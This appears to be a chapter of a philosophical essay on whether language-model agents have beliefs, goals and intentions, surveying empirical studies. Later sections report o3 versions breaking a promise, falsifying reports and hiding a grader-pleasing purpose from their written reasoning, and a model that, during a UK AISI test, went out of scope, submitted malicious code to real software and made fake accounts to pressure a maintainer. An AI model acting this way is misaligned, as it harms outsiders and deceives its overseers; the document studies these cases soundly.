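The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi denies that language models have beliefs, desires or intentions. In her view, they are statistical systems that reproduce patterns in text, and behaving like an agent does not give them the capacities that make something an agent (reported from a symposium by Facal, 2026, in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*).

Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, also philosophers, think that being trained to predict text does not settle whether a language model has beliefs. Evolution selected animals for reproducing, not for having true beliefs, but keeping track of the truth helped them reproduce. Keeping track of the truth might also help a model predict text, so whether models do it is an empirical question. In 2023 they tested two kinds of probe that other researchers had designed to detect, from a model's activations,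 whether the model took a sentence to be true. Probes that worked on ordinary sentences often failed on sentences containing "not", so they were probably detecting something other than truth.

That result counts against those probes, but the model might still have beliefs they did not detect. Herrmann and Levinstein later proposed four requirements for treating an internal state as a belief. It should be accurate, be consistent with the model's other beliefs, work in the same way across different subjects, and affect what the model does.

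Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini argue that the case for beliefs and desires is much stronger once a model runs in a loop with a memory. They discuss the "generative agents" that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023, in which a language model controls each character in a simulated town. A program saves what each character sees and does, retrieves the relevant entries when the character has to act, and prompts the model to write a plan for each day. One character, Isabella, starts with the aim of holding a Valentine's party. She invites other characters, and those who agree to come change their own plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini hold that some of the written entries function as beliefs and others as desires. If functioning that way is enough to count as a belief or desire, the whole agent has both, even if the model alone has neither.

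Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil applied a stricter standard to the same system. In their theory, an agent's behavior depends on its history, the ways it can act, and its surroundings, and its behavior changes all three. An agent must also be able to form new goals, as a capuchin monkey may do when it learns to crack food open with a stone and then tries cracking other things. Language models alone did not meet these conditions in 2024. Neither did Coscientist, because it had a fixed set of four tools and started afresh after each experiment. Park's characters had histories and formed new plans, but only inside a simulation. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil proposed combining the two designs and expected systems that met their conditions to appear soon.

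Developers have since combined these parts. Current agents can keep notes between sessions, write programs to use as tools, and act on the open internet. The 2024 argument still applies to a model that only answers questions, but it no longer excludes the best-equipped agents, except perhaps on the condition about new goals. An agent that writes itself a sub-task has formed a goal of a kind, though it usually drops the sub-task when the user's task ends. Frank Martela went further in 2025, claiming that generative agents built on language models have functional free will. List mentions this claim but only sets out the criteria himself.

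Murray Shanahan and colleagues recommend describing a chatbot as playing a role. On this view, the character may want something, but we should not conclude that the model wants it. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person thinks of an object and then answers questions about it, but a language model need not have picked one. If the player gives up and asks what the object was, the model names something that fits its earlier answers, and rerunning that last step may produce a different object that fits them equally well.

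Shanahan and colleagues point out that a role-playing agent can still do harm, because a model playing a character that wants to survive could use real tools to act on that wish. Role play also does not show that the agent lacks goals. If the program keeps the same character throughout a task, and the character's aims determine which tools the agent uses, those aims function much like goals. But the game shows that a model can behave as if it had settled on something when it has not.

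### When a task list is an intention

The model in the game would have settled on an object if it had written "teapot" in a private note before the first question and its answers had depended on that note. A task list could settle a choice between holes in the same way. Suppose our robot's list begins with "Go to hole B". If the entry makes the model look for a route to B, keeps other holes out of its comparisons and stays in place when a slightly better hole opens, it plays all three roles that Bratman gave to intentions. If the model reads the list but compares every hole again before each move, the list accompanies its behaviour but does not guide it.

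In Park's town, plans do affect behaviour. After new observations, the program prompts the model to decide whether the character should react or continue with its plan, so the character follows its plan by default. Human judges also found the characters less believable when the researchers removed planning. But believable behaviour is weak evidence of commitment, since a character with no better option would follow its plan even if it weren't committed to it.

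In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues tested more directly whether the reasoning that models write before they answer affects the answer. They cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, then checked whether the final answer changed. It changed often on some tasks and hardly ever on others. So we can't tell just from reading a model's reasoning whether it guided the answer.

A model may also act for a reason it never writes down. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 on tasks designed to reveal whether they were trying to satisfy the program that scored them. The models wrote about that program in 30–32% of runs but took final actions aimed at satisfying it in 39–42%, so in at least some runs the written reasoning left out the purpose of the action.

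### A language model on a grid

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, gave a small open model, GPT-OSS-20B, a task much like our robot's. The model received a text grid showing walls and a goal square, and chose one move at a time. Its moves were optimal 97.3% of the time on 7 by 7 grids and 78.7% of the time on 15 by 15 grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the agent was not relying on a habit such as always moving right.

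The instruction did not fully control the agent's behaviour. When the grid contained a key that opened nothing, the agent collected it in 17% of runs, and 75% of the agent's wasted moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from its training text that keys matter in games. When the key opened a door on the way to the goal, the agent fetched it and reached the goal every time.

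They then trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations just before it began to reason. The better probe labelled about 70% of squares correctly, and on average it placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions. The activations seem to contain an approximate map, which may explain some of the agent's mistakes, because about 58% of its wrong moves would have been right if that map had been accurate. Some of these matches may be due to chance, since there are only four moves and often more than one is optimal.

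Other probes tested for plans. A probe predicted the model's next move correctly 41.5% of the time before the model had reasoned and 66.5% of the time afterward. The best probe for predicting five moves in a row used activations from before the reasoning and was right in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The model seems to represent the whole route roughly at first and mainly the next step by the time it acts.

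This evidence is weaker than the evidence from Sokoban. When Bush and colleagues changed the Sokoban network's plan, it took the other route. When Arghal and colleagues replaced activations with those from a grid where the agent or the goal was elsewhere, the model's choices changed only if they did this in every layer at once. Changing a single layer at the places where the probes had worked had no effect. Probes can read the map there, but nobody has shown that the agent uses it to choose its moves.

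### Skill and effort

An agent may fail because it lacks the skill to reach a goal or because it does not use the skill it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two. They define goal-directedness as

(actual score − random score) / (score with full use of its skills − random score).

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Picking blocks at random gives 15 cm on average, and the model would reach 18 cm if it used all its skill at measuring blocks. If it reaches 17 cm, its goal-directedness is 2/3. A model that measures blocks poorly can still score 1 if it makes full use of the skill it has.

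Everitt and colleagues tested eight models on tasks of this kind, with three to five blocks and a measuring tool whose readings varied slightly. They first estimated each model's skill by asking it only to work out the height of one block. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure them several times, and continued without doing so. No model was fully goal-directed on the tasks that required measuring, and telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little.

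The models ranked in roughly the same order on different tasks, which suggests that the measure captures something stable about each model. The scores are now old, since the newest of these models dates from early 2025. They also concern only the goal in the prompt. A model that has learned to give short answers may stop measuring because it also has the goal of keeping its answer short.

Another task tested persistence by having the model build a tower of 15 blocks, which collapsed at a height the researchers had set in advance. The model could then give up or start again. Apart from Google's Gemini models, models that scored higher on goal-directedness were also more likely to rebuild. This is evidence that they kept a goal after a setback, but a robot that recalculated at every step would also rebuild if the tower was still worth having.

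### Coherent preferences

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked in 2025 whether language models have anything like a utility function of their own. They described 500 possible outcomes and repeatedly asked each model which of two it preferred. They then gave each outcome a mean utility μ and a variance σ², chosen so that the formula

P(prefers x to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

matched the model's answers as closely as possible. Φ turns a number into a probability between 0 and 1. If hole B has a mean of 10, hole A has a mean of 6 and both have a variance of 8, the number is 4/√16 = 1, and the model should pick B about 84% of the time.

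The formula fitted larger models better. Larger models also had circular preferences less often, and the largest had them in fewer than 1% of cases. The value larger models put on a lottery was closer to the average value of its prizes, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory requires. When the researchers asked open questions, the largest models chose the outcome with the highest estimated utility more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems emerge in models as they grow.

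Critics doubt that the answers reveal anything so stable. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found in 2025 that models' answers to questions about values vary a good deal with the format of the question. Forcing a choice between two outcomes also makes it hard for a model to express indifference. Mazeika and colleagues asked each question in both orders and averaged the results, so a model that always picked the first option would count as indifferent. This corrects for the order of the options but not for other effects of format.

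Even perfectly coherent answers could come from a model playing a consistent character, since people's opinions in the training text are fairly coherent too. A more serious problem is that nearly all the evidence consists of answers to questions. To show that these utilities work as goals, an experimenter would have to give the agent a task with tools in which its actions affect the same outcomes, and see whether it works harder for the ones it ranked higher.

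### Siding with the grader

Højmark and colleagues looked for signs that models try to please the grader, the program that scores their work during reinforcement learning. Developers do not want models to have this goal. As long as the grader rewards what users want, a model with this goal will behave like one that tries to do what its users want. To distinguish the two, the researchers changed what models believed about the grader.

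Researchers trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and company leaders who insist on honesty. For the other copy, they swapped the two preferences. If the documents had described only the grader, a well-meaning model might have inferred that its developers shared the grader's preference, and its behaviour would not have shown whom it was trying to please. The researchers first tested the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It usually identified the right party, but it had trouble with the model trained to please users.

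They then applied it to versions of o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then found that it could finish only by using it. The rates of breaking the promise were:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
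|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The same pattern appeared in a second task, in which the model could falsify reports, and in harmless choices of coding style, where the late version sided more with the grader against users, company leaders and the law. When the documents described conflicts between two of these other parties, the differences changed comparatively little during training, so the late version had not simply become more responsive to documents about anyone's wishes.

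This bears on the dispute over whether reward is ever a trained agent's goal. A Q-learner with fixed values has no concept of a grader, but a language model has read about graders, and here the model's belief about what the grader wanted changed what it did. The experiment doesn't show whether the model wanted approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. The trend was also weaker on some coding tasks, and the tests used versions that OpenAI had not trained for safety. Still, Højmark and colleagues cite similar evidence from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. When researchers suppressed that model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training.

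### A judgement that did not govern the act

In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 acted against outsiders during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. The model's task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) describes the most severe case, in which the model submitted malicious code to real people's software and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No harm resulted. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model went beyond the test's scope in 9 of 43 runs. AISI had deliberately given it internet access, and its usual cyber safeguards were off.

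The fake accounts were useful only for getting the code accepted, so the agent was working out means to an end. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then replayed the situation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, 2026). Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies.

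A person who knowingly does harm may be weak-willed or may not care enough. Neither description obviously fits a model that judges an act harmful in one conversation and performs it in another, because the judgement does not carry over. The agent may also have believed something different while acting. Järviniemi and colleagues report that it often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation.

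If the agent was willing to attack only because it believed the situation was a simulation, correcting that belief should make attacks rarer. If correcting it made no difference, the agent's talk of simulation would be a justification that didn't influence the attack. Either way, we can't learn what an agent will do by asking it what it thinks of the act.

### The five tests applied

Language-model agents pass the tracking test because their notes and tool results record how things are, and new results change those records. The blurred map in GPT-OSS-20B suggests that the network also tracks its surroundings internally, although the evidence that it uses this map is incomplete.

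The instruction in the prompt is a separate target, which an experimenter can change from "reach B" to "reach A" without changing the description of the grid. Targets that come from training are harder to isolate. The grader is the best-supported of these, because researchers have found a representation of it in one model and changed the model's behaviour by suppressing that representation. The utilities that Mazeika and colleagues inferred are weaker candidates, since nobody has shown that agents work towards them.

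A language-model agent's actions depend on some of its beliefs, but it is doubtful that they depend on others. The late version of o3 kept or broke its promise according to what it believed about the grader, and GPT-4 stopped hinting at a banana once the user had mentioned one. Yet Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. An agent may therefore act on one belief and ignore another that matters more to us, so each belief needs its own test.

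The evidence for commitment is the weakest. Agents rebuild fallen towers and carry out attacks in several steps, but none of these experiments compares an agent's choices before and after it settles on a plan. An experimenter could run the same two-copy test as on the Sokoban network. It would be easier here because everything the agent carries forward is text. She would give both copies of the robot the same record of moves, but give only one a task list that says "Go to hole B". If the copy with the list needed a bigger improvement before it switched to a new hole, the list would be constraining its choice. She should repeat the test with a list that the agent knows another program wrote, in case it treats any list as an order from its user.

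Whether a goal belongs to the model depends on which goal we consider. The goal in the prompt is the user's, and Facal reports that this is why Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre denies that AI systems are agents in the philosophical sense. Barandiaran, who spoke at the same symposium, described current AI as intelligence without agency because nothing in it maintains itself. Jeff Sebo warned against holding machines to a stricter standard than people, whose goals come from biology and upbringing. Pleasing the grader is a better candidate for the model's own goal, since it arose in training against the developers' wishes, though it would not meet Barandiaran's requirement of self-maintenance.

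Frankfurt's version of ownership requires an agent to endorse or reject its own motives, and for him a person cares which of her desires moves her to act. A language model can write a detailed criticism of its goals, which none of the other robots can do. But Mythos 5 often judged an attack harmful and carried it out anyway, so its ability to criticise an action is not yet good evidence that it endorses or rejects its motives in Frankfurt's sense.
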